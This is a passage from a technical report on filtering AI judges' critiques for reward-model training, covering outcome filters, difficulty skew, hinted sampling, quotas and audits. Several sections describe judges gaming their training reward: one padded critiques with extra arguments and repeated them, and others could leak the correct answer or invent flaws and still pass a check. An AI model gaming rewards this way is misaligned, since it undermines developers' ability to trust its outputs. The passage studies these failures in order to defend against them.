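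| R-Align's model-written reference | One reference per pair and one comparison per critique | Any labelled pair | The reference contains the same bad reason | Reward only |
| EnGRICH's keypoints | One list per pair and one check per critique | Any labelled pair | The false claim isn't about a listed keypoint | Reward only |
| Judge without a reference | One model call per critique | Any critique | The reason is false but plausible | Data filter, combined with merging critiques |
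| Repair | Several revisions per critique, plus scoring | Flawed answers whose revisions a program or model can score | The critique gives away the correct answer | Data filter and reward |

Some of these weaknesses appeared in training. RM-NLHF first measured only the share of human arguments that a critique covered. The judge learned to write far too many arguments, which raised its reward but lowered its benchmark scores. Switching to F1 discouraged this because F1 penalises unmatched arguments. After longer training, however, the judge began repeating the same argument, so RM-NLHF added an instruction for the grading model to check for repetition first.

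Wang and colleagues match reasons one to one, but their formula doesn't penalise extra reasons at the end of the list, and they don't limit the list's length during training. A judge could therefore add guesses after its best reasons without lowering its reward. EnGRICH's formula only counts errors about the keypoints, so a critique could cover all of them and also invent a flaw without losing any reward.

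R-Align covers pairs that have only a label by using a reference from Gemini 3 Pro. The reference must justify the label, if necessary by citing minor differences such as tone or brevity. If the label is wrong, the check will favour critiques that repeat the same justification.

A critique can pass a repair check most easily by stating the correct answer. A critique of the train problem could say "the journey lasts 1 hour 45 minutes" after a false account of B's mistake, and the correcting model could copy the answer. A developer can reduce this risk by deleting the correct answer from the critique before giving it to the correcting model. If a reward model scores the revisions, a critique could also pass by suggesting changes that raise the score, such as making the answer longer.

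Reference checks are relatively quick. For a 7-billion-parameter judge, RM-NLHF reports 156 seconds per training step with outcome rewards and 289 with its own method. Scoring critiques while others were still being written cut the 289 seconds to 196. A repair check with 32 revisions per critique would need far more computation. With either check, it makes sense to run the outcome filter first, so that only critiques with correct verdicts need the extra computation.

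The second check also discards data. At the rates of spurious correctness that Lai and colleagues measured on HelpSteer3, a developer would have to sample about 1.7 times as many critiques from Qwen3-14B, or about 2.4 times as many from RRM-32B, to end up with the same number.

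## How filtering loses hard cases, and how to keep them

Judges make more mistakes on hard items, so a filter removes more of the critiques of those items. The critiques that pass are also more likely to give bad reasons. A developer can therefore get cleaner data that teaches the reward model less about the cases that are difficult for it.

### Easy and hard pairs in the same data

Suppose a judge writes one critique for each of 500 easy and 500 hard pairs of answers. It gives the correct verdict on 95% of the easy pairs and 55% of the hard ones. As in the earlier examples, 95% of the critiques with sound reasons end in the correct verdict.

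| | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Critiques written | 500 | 500 |
| Sound before filtering | 450 (90%) | 100 (20%) |
| Critiques that pass an outcome filter | 475 | 275 |
| Sound among those that pass | 428 (90%) | 95 (35%) |

Filtering reduces hard pairs from 50% of the data to 37%. It raises the share of hard-pair critiques with sound reasons, but almost two thirds of the hard-pair critiques it keeps still have bad ones. This is easy to miss because the share with sound reasons across all the data rises from 55% to 70%.

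A second check on the critiques' reasons makes the skew worse. Even a perfect check would keep 428 critiques of easy pairs and 95 of hard pairs, so hard pairs would fall to 18% of the critiques kept.

Making verdicts harder to guess involves a similar trade-off. If there were nine possible verdicts and the unsound critiques were spread evenly across them, 68% of the kept critiques of hard items would be sound, but hard items would make up only 24% of the data.

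### How far the data drifts

Two studies from 2024 measured this drift in solutions to mathematics problems. One of them, *DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), examined part of MetaMathQA, a training set built by sampling solutions from GPT-3.5 and keeping those with the correct answer. The problems came from MATH, which has five difficulty levels. The filter left no new solution for 51.1% of the problems at the hardest level, and solutions to that level made up only 10.5% of the filtered data, even though it has more problems than any other level. The bias was weaker on GSM8K, where the model could solve most problems. A current model would lose far fewer MATH problems than GPT-3.5 did, but the same drift should appear on problems that are hard for it.

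Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling*, studied what happens when a model repeatedly trains on its own filtered solutions. The drift toward easy problems grew with each round, and accuracy stopped improving after about three rounds. With only one or two samples per problem, some models became worse than they were after training on the original human solutions. Adding a reference solution for every problem the model had failed to solve improved the results, which suggests that the missing problems mattered, although the extra data may also have helped. Repeatedly filtering a judge's critiques and retraining the judge on them is a similar process.

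When a verdict has only two options, a critique can pass by luck, so fewer hard items should disappear completely. The loss is larger when the judge has to locate an error. Zhang and colleagues list the accuracy of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as a judge on each part of ProcessBench. If the labels are accurate, an outcome filter keeps the judge's critiques at these same rates. If half the solutions in each part contained an error, the filter would keep about 80% of the critiques on GSM8K and 64% of those on Omni-MATH, the hardest part. Omni-MATH would then make up 44% of the filtered data if the two parts started with equal numbers of critiques.

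### Bad reasons on hard problems

In the example, the critiques that passed the filter were much less sound for hard pairs than for easy ones. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in solutions. They sampled eight solutions per problem from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, randomly picked some of those with correct answers, and checked every step by hand. A substantial share had a flawed step, and that share grew with problem difficulty. Experts who re-examined solutions for Rao and colleagues also rejected more of them on problems the model seldom solved.

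ProcessBench includes solutions that reach the correct answer but contain a wrong step. There are 7 for GSM8K problems, 94 for MATH, 161 for OlympiadBench and 259 for Omni-MATH. The four parts aren't all the same size, so these counts are only roughly comparable.

Two-way verdicts are much easier to guess than olympiad answers, so the difference in soundness between easy and hard items should be even larger for pairwise critiques.

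### Whether filtered models do badly on hard problems

Zhang and colleagues released a 7-billion-parameter process reward model trained on labels that passed their consensus filter. The model doesn't struggle with hard problems, which suggests that filtering didn't remove most of the useful hard cases.

| Labels or judge | F1 on GSM8K | F1 on Omni-MATH | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo labels, unfiltered | 74.0 | 19.8 | 54.2 |
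| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, used directly as a judge | 76.2 | 52.2 | 24.0 |
| Released model, trained on filtered labels | 82.4 | 66.3 | 16.1 |

The released model loses less accuracy on hard problems than the judge that helped filter its data, so filtering can be compatible with good performance on them. Unfiltered Monte Carlo labels are especially unreliable on these problems, and the benefit of removing bad labels may outweigh the loss of some good ones.

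But the scores don't show that the filter kept the hard cases. The released model and the model trained on unfiltered labels learned from different sets of solutions, so the filter isn't the only difference between them. A reward model can also do fairly well on hard problems without training on any. The model that Zhang and colleagues trained on human labels was trained only on MATH problems, yet it scored 44.3 on Omni-MATH, more than twice the score of the model trained on unfiltered Monte Carlo labels. To check, a developer would have to count the hard cases before and after filtering.

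### Flawless solutions pass more easily than flawed ones

A filter can also change the ratio of correct to incorrect solutions, because a critique of a correct solution only has to approve every step, while a critique of an incorrect one has to locate the error. The table shows how many of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's critiques would pass a filter that uses accurate step labels. The last column assumes that half the solutions contain an error before filtering.

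| Part of ProcessBench | Passes on flawless solutions | Passes on flawed solutions | Flawed share after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 96.9% | 62.8% | 39% |
| MATH | 93.1% | 46.3% | 33% |
| OlympiadBench | 92.6% | 38.7% | 29% |
| Omni-MATH | 90.9% | 36.6% | 29% |

The two skews add up. The filter keeps 97% of critiques of flawless solutions to school problems, but only 37% of critiques of flawed solutions to the hardest olympiad problems. A reward model trained on the filtered critiques may learn to approve solutions to hard problems too readily.

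The direction of the skew depends on the judge. The next table repeats the calculation for four judges on OlympiadBench.

| Judge | Passes on flawless solutions | Passes on flawed solutions | Flawed share after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct | 97.3% | 19.5% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 92.6% | 38.7% | 29% |
| o1-mini | 95.6% | 80.2% | 46% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 54.6% | 61.4% | 53% |

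The skew almost disappears with o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, and reverses with QwQ-32B-Preview, because that model rejects many flawless solutions. A developer should therefore measure both retention rates before correcting the balance.

Requiring agreement usually increases the skew. In the earlier invented example of a judge and Monte Carlo labels, half of the solutions were flawed, but only 21% of those the filter kept were labeled as containing an error. Another 14% were flawed solutions that both sources had accepted, which would train the reward model to treat flawed solutions as correct.

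Adding more judges won't necessarily help. *A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation* (2026) derives conditions under which a majority vote recovers every class, however rare, as the number of annotators grows. For each class, the annotators who are good at recognising it must outweigh those who are bad at it. A panel of judges that seldom find errors can have high average accuracy and still fail this condition for flawed solutions. When choosing judges, a developer should check their accuracy on flawed solutions as well as their overall accuracy.

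Yet the released Qwen model is stricter than its judge on OlympiadBench. It accepts 85.5% of the flawless solutions, compared with the judge's 92.6%, and finds 55.7% of the errors, compared with the judge's 38.7%. A skew in the data therefore doesn't always carry over to the model, at least when the training set is large.

Filtering can skew pairwise critiques in a similar way. Suppose a judge favours long answers and is right on 90% of pairs in which the longer answer is better but only 60% of the others. If the two kinds of pair are equally common at first, filtering will reduce the share in which the shorter answer is better from 50% to 40%. A reward model trained on the filtered data could learn a preference for length that the original labels didn't contain.

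### What the remedies do to the example

The table shows how several remedies affect the easy and hard pairs above, assuming that the samples are independent and that only a pair's difficulty determines how likely each sample is to be right or sound.

| Procedure | Critiques sampled | Critiques kept | Hard share | Sound, all kept | Sound, hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample per pair | 1,000 | 750 | 37% | 70% | 35% |
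| One sample, then drop easy critiques until the two groups are equal | 1,000 | 550 | 50% | 62% | 35% |
| Sample until one critique passes, at most eight times | About 1,430 | 999 | 50% | 62% | 35% |
| Three samples, then drop pairs with three correct verdicts | 3,000 | About 714 | 81% | 45% | 35% |
| Sample until one passes both the outcome filter and a perfect check on reasons, at most eight times | About 2,730 | About 907 | 45% | 100% | 100% |

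Only the last procedure improves the critiques of hard pairs beyond what the outcome filter already does. The others change the number of hard pairs, and the critiques become less sound overall as the share of hard pairs rises.

Checks on a critique's reasons are far from perfect. If Gemini 2.5 Pro did the checking with the accuracy measured on 49 critiques, the share of sound critiques on the hard pairs would rise from 35% to 59%, or to 86% if it had a human critique for comparison. These estimates assume that it makes no more mistakes on hard pairs than on the rest, which is probably optimistic.

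### Sampling hard items more often

Tong and colleagues tested two ways of spending more samples on hard problems. The first collected the same number of correct solutions for every problem. The second made that number proportional to difficulty, measured as the share of a model's attempts that failed. Both methods and an ordinary rejection-sampling baseline produced about 590,000 training examples each, so the amount of data doesn't affect the comparison. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

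| Model trained on the data | Ordinary sampling | Equal numbers | More for hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 34.3% | 37.4% | 38.8% |
| Llama3-8B | 35.2% | 38.7% | 39.7% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 48.3% | 49.2% | 49.4% |
| Llama3-70B | 48.5% | 49.1% | 49.3% |

The gain was about 3 to 4.5 points for the two weaker models and about 1 point or less for the others. Favouring hard problems slightly lowered accuracy on GSM8K for all four models, so a developer who favours them should keep some easy items.

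Hard problems needed more than one solution each. Adding a single correct solution for each problem that ordinary sampling had missed didn't improve accuracy on MATH much. Similarly, having at least one critique of every hard item may not be enough.

The last few problems took most of the computation. Reaching the target number of solutions for 90% of the problems required about 5 million samples when every problem had the same target, and more than 15 million when the target depended on difficulty. The researchers went past 95%, which took about 150 million samples in total and about 160 days of computation on one A100 data-centre graphics processor. They suggest that stopping at 85% or 90% might work almost as well.

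*Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) limits this work by retrying only the problems that no sample has solved. For example, every problem might get two attempts, the unsolved ones ten more, and those still unsolved another hundred. This suits mathematics but not two-way verdicts. A judge that guesses has a 75% chance of matching the label at least once in two attempts, so most of the pairs it doesn't understand would never reach the second round. A developer could instead retry every pair on which fewer than, say, six of eight verdicts are correct.

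Drawing more samples also helps less if a model keeps repeating the same mistake. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) describes mathematics problems on which a model often fails and reaches nearly the same wrong answer each time. If a judge behaves that way on a pair, further samples will mostly repeat the wrong verdict.

Sampling until one critique passes can also cancel the filter's benefit, as in the earlier example of keeping one critique per pair. If the judge always has sound reasons on 100 of the 500 hard pairs and guesses on the other 400, only about 20% of the kept critiques of hard pairs will be sound, compared with 35% in the table.

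### Showing the judge the label

A developer can put the correct verdict in the prompt instead of sampling more critiques. Liu and colleagues call this hinted sampling. For the first stage of training their generative reward model, DeepSeek-GRM, they had an earlier DeepSeek model write three critiques of each item without the hint and one with it. They applied their rule against items that are too easy only to the unhinted critiques.

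Hints recover hard items with very little sampling, but they make the outcome filter almost useless. A judge that already knows the verdict can match it whatever its reasons, so sound and unsound critiques pass at nearly the same rate. For the train journey, a hinted judge might write:

> Answer A gives the correct duration, so answer B must contain a mistake in its working. Verdict: A.

Nothing in this critique is false, but it doesn't explain what the mistake is. It justifies a verdict that the judge was given.

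In the example, 35% of the unhinted critiques that passed on hard pairs had sound reasons. A hinted critique is a better choice only if the hint raises that share. It might, because a judge who knows that answer B is wrong knows where to look.

In the DeepSeek ablation described earlier, hinted critiques helped less than unhinted ones did. Liu and colleagues suspect that shortcuts in the hinted critiques explain the difference, but the scores on separate tests don't quite fit this explanation. On PPE Correctness, which has tasks with checkable answers, removing the hinted critiques lowered the score by 1.4 points, while removing the unhinted ones lowered it by 1.0. Hints may have helped most there because they recovered items that the model couldn't judge unaided. The 0.4-point difference is small, though, and the two sets of critiques probably weren't the same size.

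Later training can also provide part of the benefit of the filtered critiques. A model trained without any of them scored 2.7 points lower after the first stage, but only 1.2 points lower after reinforcement learning.

A hint doesn't have to reveal the whole answer. In their study of repeated self-training, Ding and colleagues compared several kinds of help for problems that a model solved less than half the time. The table shows the results for Llama3-8B, with accuracy averaged over three tests.

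| Help on hard problems | Solutions sampled | Problems solved at least once | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, eight samples per problem | 240,000 | 68.6% | 36.9% |
| Up to 64 more samples | 850,000 | 86.4% | 38.2% |
| Up to 128 more samples | 1,260,000 | 88.7% | 37.6% |
| Correct answer | 310,000 | 98.5% | 38.7% |
| Full reference solution | 290,000 | 99.8% | 39.1% |
| Feedback from a stronger model after a failure | 310,000 | 97.3% | 39.3% |
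| First steps of a reference solution | 320,000 | 90.2% | 41.6% |

Every kind of help gave higher accuracy than extra samples alone, with at most 38% as many samples as the method that allowed 64 extra samples. Showing only the first steps of a solution worked best on this model and on two of the other three, although it recovered fewer problems than the other kinds of help. The number of hard items recovered is therefore a poor measure of a hint's value. Showing the full solution made the model more likely to skip steps, which resembles the shortcuts in DeepSeek's hinted critiques.

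For critiques of step-by-step solutions, the equivalent would be to give the judge the correct marks for the first few steps and let it continue. For pairs of answers, the developer could show the judge one point from a human critique without revealing which answer was preferred. EnGRICH similarly shows a judge the keypoints it missed and asks for a new verdict. In each case the judge still has to reach the verdict itself, so the outcome filter is still informative.

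### Quotas by difficulty and class

*Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) warns that a minority class or group might vanish from a filtered data set. The simplest protection is to set a quota for each kind of item and fill it with the best items of that kind.

*Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes PROF, a method that uses a quota when training models to solve mathematics problems by reinforcement learning. For each problem, the model might write sixteen solutions, of which eight go into training. An existing process reward model scores every step, and PROF averages the scores for each solution. It then ranks the solutions with correct answers separately from those with incorrect answers and keeps as close to four of each as possible. If fourteen are correct and two are incorrect, it keeps six of the correct solutions and both incorrect ones.

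PROF keeps the correct solutions with the highest average scores, since a low score suggests that the answer was right for the wrong reasons. Claude, a language model from Anthropic, found flawed reasoning in 26% of the correct solutions in a sample of 2,000 from one base model. Keeping only the better-scoring half of the correct solutions removed 66% of the flawed ones. About 18% of the solutions kept were still flawed, which is a modest improvement given that half of the correct solutions were discarded.

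When the researchers ranked correct and incorrect solutions together instead of separately, the filter removed too many incorrect ones and gave the worst results of the versions they compared. They explain that an incorrect solution often contains several correct steps, which raise its average score. PROF treats a high score on a wrong answer as a conflict, so a single ranking discards many of these solutions.

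With separate ranking, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 51.7% on five tests, compared with 49.9% for ordinary training. With equal compute, the advantage was especially large on problems that the base model had never solved. But a version that kept the numbers balanced and chose solutions at random was only slightly better than ordinary training. The quota seems mainly to have prevented harm, while most of the gain came from choosing better correct solutions.

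Ranking the incorrect solutions was riskier. On a Llama model, ordinary training averaged 23.6%. Ranking lowered that to 22.7%, while choosing incorrect solutions at random raised it to 25.4%. The process reward model was trained on Qwen solutions, so it may have been less reliable on Llama's.

These experiments trained a solver, so a developer would have to adapt the method for critiques. One option is to group items by difficulty and correct verdict, then rank the critiques within each group by checking their reasons. If the groups must be equal in size, the smallest one limits how many critiques can be kept. In the example, equal groups would leave 550 of the 750 critiques, and sampling more critiques on hard pairs would make up the difference.

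A quota for hard pairs also keeps mislabeled pairs in the training data. If a pair has the wrong label, a good judge will usually disagree with the label, so the pair will look hard. Contested preferences can look hard for the same reason. A developer should have people check some of the pairs with the highest failure rates before setting the quota.

DeepSeek-GRM's rule of discarding items on which every verdict is right has the same weakness. With three samples, it would remove 86% of the easy pairs in the example and 17% of the hard ones. Mislabelled pairs with at least one verdict matching the label would almost always remain. The published ablations remove all the unhinted critiques at once, so the rule's own effect is unknown.

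### Down-weighting and relabelling

A developer can give doubtful critiques less weight in training instead of discarding them. *Unified Text-Image Generation with Weakness-Targeted Post-Training* (2026) compared the two approaches for an image generator. One version kept only the 57.1% of 357,300 samples that scored at least 0.5 and weighted them equally. The other weighted samples by their scores, and it did better on every benchmark. The filtered version did no better than the untuned model on several of them. Image scores differ from verdicts on critiques, so this result is only a reason to try weighting.

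Weighting can bring back the skew. If each critique in the example were weighted by its chance of being sound, critiques of hard pairs would have only 18% of the total weight, the same share they would have after a perfect check on reasons. To avoid this, the developer can scale the weights so that easy and hard pairs each have a fixed total, while sounder critiques still count for more within each group.

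Relabelling keeps an item by correcting whichever part is wrong. It works best when the developer knows the cause of the mismatch, as when a critique's reasons support the label but its final letter doesn't, or when a Monte Carlo label marks a flawed step as correct because later steps recovered from it. If the cause is unclear, replacing the label with the judge's verdict could give a hard example a wrong label in place of a correct one. Human relabelling is safer, and a developer who can have only a few items relabelled could start with flawed solutions to hard problems, since the filter removes the largest share of those.

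## Testing whether the filter helped

A filter can leave too many bad critiques in the data, which a developer can check for by reading a sample of critiques. It can also remove so many good ones that the reward model gets worse, which a developer can test for by training on different versions of the data.

### Reading a sample

The developer mixes random samples of kept and discarded critiques and gives them to readers without saying which group each came from. It's best to hide the outcome label too, because readers who know it may be too easily convinced by reasons that support it. The readers mark whether each verdict is correct and, separately, whether the reasons support a correct verdict.

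If a share p of n critiques is sound, the 95% interval is roughly

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

If 74% of a sample of 400 kept critiques are sound, the 95% margin of error is about 4 points either way. With 100 critiques, it is about 9 points. A sample of 400 can therefore distinguish a soundness rate of 74% from 60%, but not from 72%.

Reading the discarded critiques can reveal problems that are hard to see in the kept ones. In the earlier example of 1,000 two-way critiques, the filter discards 230, of which 30 (13%) have sound reasons but end in the wrong letter. If 10% of the outcome labels are wrong, the filter discards 284, of which 84 (30%) have sound reasons. Among the kept critiques, the share with sound reasons falls only from 74% to 72%. A reader would probably notice the bad labels after reading 100 discarded critiques but miss them after reading 400 kept ones.

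Marking a critique's reasons and verdict separately helps to explain why the filter discarded it. If a discarded critique has sound reasons and a correct verdict, its label is wrong. If the reasons are sound but the verdict is wrong, the critic made a mistake in going from the reasons to the verdict.

A random sample may contain too few critiques of hard pairs to estimate their rate precisely. If 37% of the kept critiques are of hard pairs, a sample of 400 includes about 148 of them, and the interval for those alone is about 8 points either way. The developer can sample more critiques of hard pairs, then weight each group by its true share when calculating the overall rate.

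### A worked audit

In *PADMÉ*, Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) sampled their data before filtering, so one audit covered both kept and discarded items. They filtered pairs of customer-service conversations instead of critiques. In each pair, they instructed an AI agent to behave better in one conversation than in the other, for example by being friendlier, and used those instructions as the label. Two language models then judged each pair in turn, and either could reject it by disagreeing with the label.

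Three people compared the conversations in each of 150 pairs, and their majority vote served as the reference.

| Group | Pairs | Label correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 150 | 110 (73%) |
| Rejected by the first judge | 36 | 14 (39%) |
| Rejected by the second judge | 10 | 8 (80%) |
| Kept | 104 | 88 (85%) |

Labels were correct for 85% of the 104 pairs the filter kept and 48% of the 46 it discarded. The 95% interval for that 37-point gap is roughly 21 to 53 points, so the filter clearly removed bad labels. Comparing kept with discarded pairs is better than comparing accuracy before and after filtering, because the kept pairs are part of the original 150. The before and after intervals (66% to 80% and 76% to 90%) therefore overlap without showing that the filter's effect is uncertain.

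Nearly all the improvement came from the first judge. The second judge rejected eight correct pairs and only two wrong ones. Ten pairs are too few for a firm conclusion, but a developer with this result should read more of its rejections before continuing to use it.

The filter kept 80% of the correctly labelled pairs and 40% of the wrongly labelled ones. Feng and colleagues use these two rates to describe a checker in their theory, and the developer can measure them only by auditing the discarded items.

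The audit covered only first attempts. Chang and colleagues regenerated rejected pairs up to twice, and 230 of their 1,000 final pairs came from these retries. The filter kept 68% of first attempts, 45% of first retries and 36% of second retries, so labels in the retried group may well be less accurate. A developer who resamples rejected items should audit the finished data set too.

The annotators also rated their confidence in each choice from 0 to 2. The average was only 0.02 higher after filtering, which suggests that the filter didn't leave mostly pairs that humans find easy. These ratings take little extra time to collect and measure difficulty without relying on a model.

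A developer who uses an audit to adjust the filter needs a fresh sample to test the result. *MetaCurate* (2026), which searches automatically for filters for coding data, includes this check. Its measure of filter quality rose by 0.067 on the examples used in the search and by 0.066 on 220 others, so the search had not simply fitted its own examples.

### Getting more from a small audit

A language model can grade far more critiques than people can read, but its errors would bias a simple average. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method for combining a few human labels with many model predictions, estimates that bias from the critiques that people have read. The estimated soundness rate is

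H + λ(G_unread − G_read)

Among the critiques that people read, H is the share they found sound, and G_read is the share the model calls sound. G_unread is the share the model calls sound among the critiques people did not read. The weight λ controls how much the model's grades count.

Suppose people grade 74% of 400 critiques as sound. The model grades 82% of the same 400 as sound, and 80% of 20,000 others. With λ set to 1, the estimate is 72%, two points below the human figure, because the model's two-point gap suggests that the 400 were slightly better than the rest.

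The benefit depends on the grader's accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 92% accurate when it had a human critique for comparison and 73% accurate without one. If a grader is equally accurate on sound and unsound critiques, the best choice of λ narrows the interval from ±4.3 points to ±2.6 at 92% accuracy, but only to ±3.9 at 73%. The method may therefore help little where no human critiques exist.

A grader might be reliable on easy pairs and misleading on hard ones. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (Xu and Sun, 2026) uses such a grader's predictions only where they are informative. The estimate remains unbiased because the same selection rule applies to items with and without human labels. In one of the paper's examples, the predictions have no overall correlation with the truth, so the ordinary method of using them all gains nothing. Using only the predictions for the upper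 half of the items lowers the variance by up to 16%.

This method corrects an estimate for the grader's errors, but it doesn't remove any bias that filtering introduced into the training data. It also requires the read and unread critiques to come from the same pool, so a developer who has read only kept critiques can't use it to estimate how sound the critiques were before filtering.

### The size-matched control

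Suppose a filter keeps 40,000 of 100,000 critiques, and reward models trained on the full and filtered sets both score 80%. The filter may have improved the data enough to make up for the smaller quantity, or 40,000 critiques may have been enough even without filtering. To find out, the developer trains a third model on a random 40,000 of the original 100,000.

| Score with random 40,000 | Effect of choosing better critiques | Effect of having fewer |
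|---|---|---|
| 77% | +3 points | −3 points |
| 80% | None | None |
| 82% | −2 points | +2 points |

The last row is unlikely but possible, for example if the filter removes useful hard cases and the full set contains many near-duplicates.

The filter also changes the mix of items. If the filtered set has fewer hard pairs than the random one, a difference in scores could come from the mix rather than the quality of the critiques. A fourth set can separate these effects if it is sampled at random from the unfiltered critiques and matches the filtered set in size and share of hard pairs.

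The models should also get equal amounts of training, since one pass through 100,000 critiques involves 2.5 times as many updates as one pass through 40,000. *TBDFiltering* (2026), which filters web text for training language models from scratch, trained models on filtered and unfiltered data for 172 billion tokens each, with the same compute. It also averaged accuracy over the last ten saved versions of each model to reduce noise.

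The main papers on consensus filtering don't include a random subset the same size as the filtered set. Zhang and colleagues compare their filtered 40% with the full set, and their appendices don't add a random subset. The GenPRM comparisons all use filtered data. *ScalePRM* comes closest, because it compares training on one check per solution chosen by voting with training on one chosen at random. But its voting removes almost no solutions, so the comparison can't show what happens when a filter discards half of the problems.

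*Atla Selene Mini* does include the control, but for a different filter. The researchers used an existing reward model to score the raw items in four large data sets and removed the low-scoring ones. They then trained judges on either the remaining items or the same number of random items, for example 20,000 of each. Filtering helped a lot on some data sets and much less on others, and the researchers used these results to decide which data sets to filter. A filter that works on one source of critiques may therefore help little on another.

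The results are easy to misread without a comparison set from which the same amount of data was removed at random. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) tested three filters on training data for a process reward model that scores data-analysis agents. When the reward model chose among four attempts, the best filter reached 38.0% accuracy, compared with 37.1% without filtering. With sixteen attempts, the unfiltered version reached 40.9% and beat all three filtered versions. The paper attributes this to strict filtering removing useful variety, but removing the same amount of data at random might have had the same effect.

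*R3* (2025) has a similar problem. An outcome filter reduced its 20,000 critiques to 14,000, and then removing items that a small model always got right left 4,000. The researchers trained on both filtered sets to study the effect of data size, but the smaller set was also harder.

Comparing training sets of different sizes can still be informative if the larger set gives worse results, as it did when *Process Reward Models That Think* compared filtering by final answers with filtering by step labels.

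Even with the right control, a single training run may be too noisy to show whether the filter helped. On a reduced training budget, *MetaCurate* scored 60.3%, compared with 58.7% for random selection, with a spread of ±1.1. If that spread is the standard deviation between runs, a developer would need eight or nine runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1.6 points.

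### When two benchmarks disagree

The choice of test can reverse the result. Zhang and colleagues tested their process reward models on ProcessBench and on best-of-eight selection, in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct writes eight solutions to a problem and the reward model picks the one with the highest product of step scores. The pick counts as correct if that solution's final answer is right. The table shows the ProcessBench results beside average best-of-eight accuracy on seven mathematics tests.

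| Source of training labels | Best of eight | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| 72B judge | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human | 64.9% | 56.5 |

Monte Carlo labels rank first in one test and last in the other, mainly because the best-of-eight test counts a solution as correct if its final answer is correct, even when a step is wrong. Suppose one solution to the return-journey problem contains two errors that cancel out, so it gives the correct time, 18:40. Another is correct until its last line, where a slip gives 18:30. A reward model that detects the first solution's errors but misses the slip will choose the second solution, which is marked wrong.

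Monte Carlo labels suit this test because they train the reward model to predict whether a solution will reach the right answer. But they don't guarantee a good score. The older public set of Monte Carlo labels scored 64.3% and 28.9 on the two tests, worse than all three sources in the table.

The order in the best-of-eight column may also be partly noise. Only 1 point separates the three models there, compared with more than 16 points on ProcessBench. All three do worse than taking the most common answer among the eight, which scores 66.2%.

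ProcessBench includes 521 solutions that have a correct answer but contain a wrong step, and these show more directly what the best-of-eight test misses. The table gives the share of these solutions in which each reward model finds the error. The published averages weight the benchmark's four parts equally, although the school-level part has only 7 such solutions. The last column instead pools all 521, using counts calculated from the published percentages.

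| Reward model | Best of eight | Errors found, average of four parts | Errors found, all 521 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, older Monte Carlo labels | 64.3% | 3.8% | 4% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 64.8% | 27.8% | 17% |
| Qwen 7B, human labels | 64.9% | 38.2% | 33% |
| Released Qwen 7B, consensus-filtered | 67.6% | 53.9% | 56% |
| Released Qwen 72B, consensus-filtered | 69.3% | 58.1% | 66% |

The first three models select solutions almost equally well, but one finds about nine times as many of these errors as another. Skywork-PRM-7B's average looks respectable mainly because it found the error in four of the seven school-level solutions.

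The two released models lead on both measures, so the benchmarks don't always conflict. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) likewise found that models that judged individual steps more accurately were also more accurate on whole runs by tool-using agents. It also found that selecting first by outcome and then by step quality gave better results than the simpler selection methods it tested.

Best-of-eight results also depend on how the developer combines the step scores. Zhang and colleagues found that using only the last step's score worked better than taking the product or the minimum for models trained on Monte Carlo labels, but worse for models trained on human or judge labels. A developer comparing filters should therefore try more than one way of combining the scores.

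The position of the lowest step score is also worth checking. In several openly available process reward models, the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions. Such a model's scores may depend mostly on the final answer, even though it scores every step.

### What to report

A reader needs the following results to judge a filter.

| Result | Breakdown |
|---|---|
| Retention rate | Each stage of the filter, easy and hard items, each correct verdict |
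| Label precision | Kept items, with an interval |
| Soundness rate | Kept and discarded critiques, with intervals |
| Reward model accuracy | Flawed and flawless solutions separately |
| Training comparison | Unfiltered, filtered and random sets, with the number of runs |
| Policy performance | Before and after training, for each kind of task |

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions separately as well as F1, which combines them and can hide large differences between models. On OlympiadBench, the Qwen model trained on the older Monte Carlo labels has an F1 of 13.7, and RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B has 13.8. Both find about 8% of the errors, but the first accepts 94% of the flawless solutions and the second only 43%. The second would therefore penalise correct work far more often if used as a reward.

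An average can also hide a decline in one area when the developer tests a policy trained against the reward model. One of the judges that Lai and colleagues trained only for correct verdicts raised its policy's average score from 53.9 to 57.6, but most of that gain came from chat. The policy's score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, doubled from 26.5 to 53.1, while its score on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition fell from 67.6 to 58.3.

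Policy training takes far more computation than the other tests, but benchmark accuracy can't replace it, because RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B had similar accuracy yet produced very different policies. A developer who has enough compute for only two policy runs should use them to compare the reward models trained on the filtered set and on the random set of the same size.
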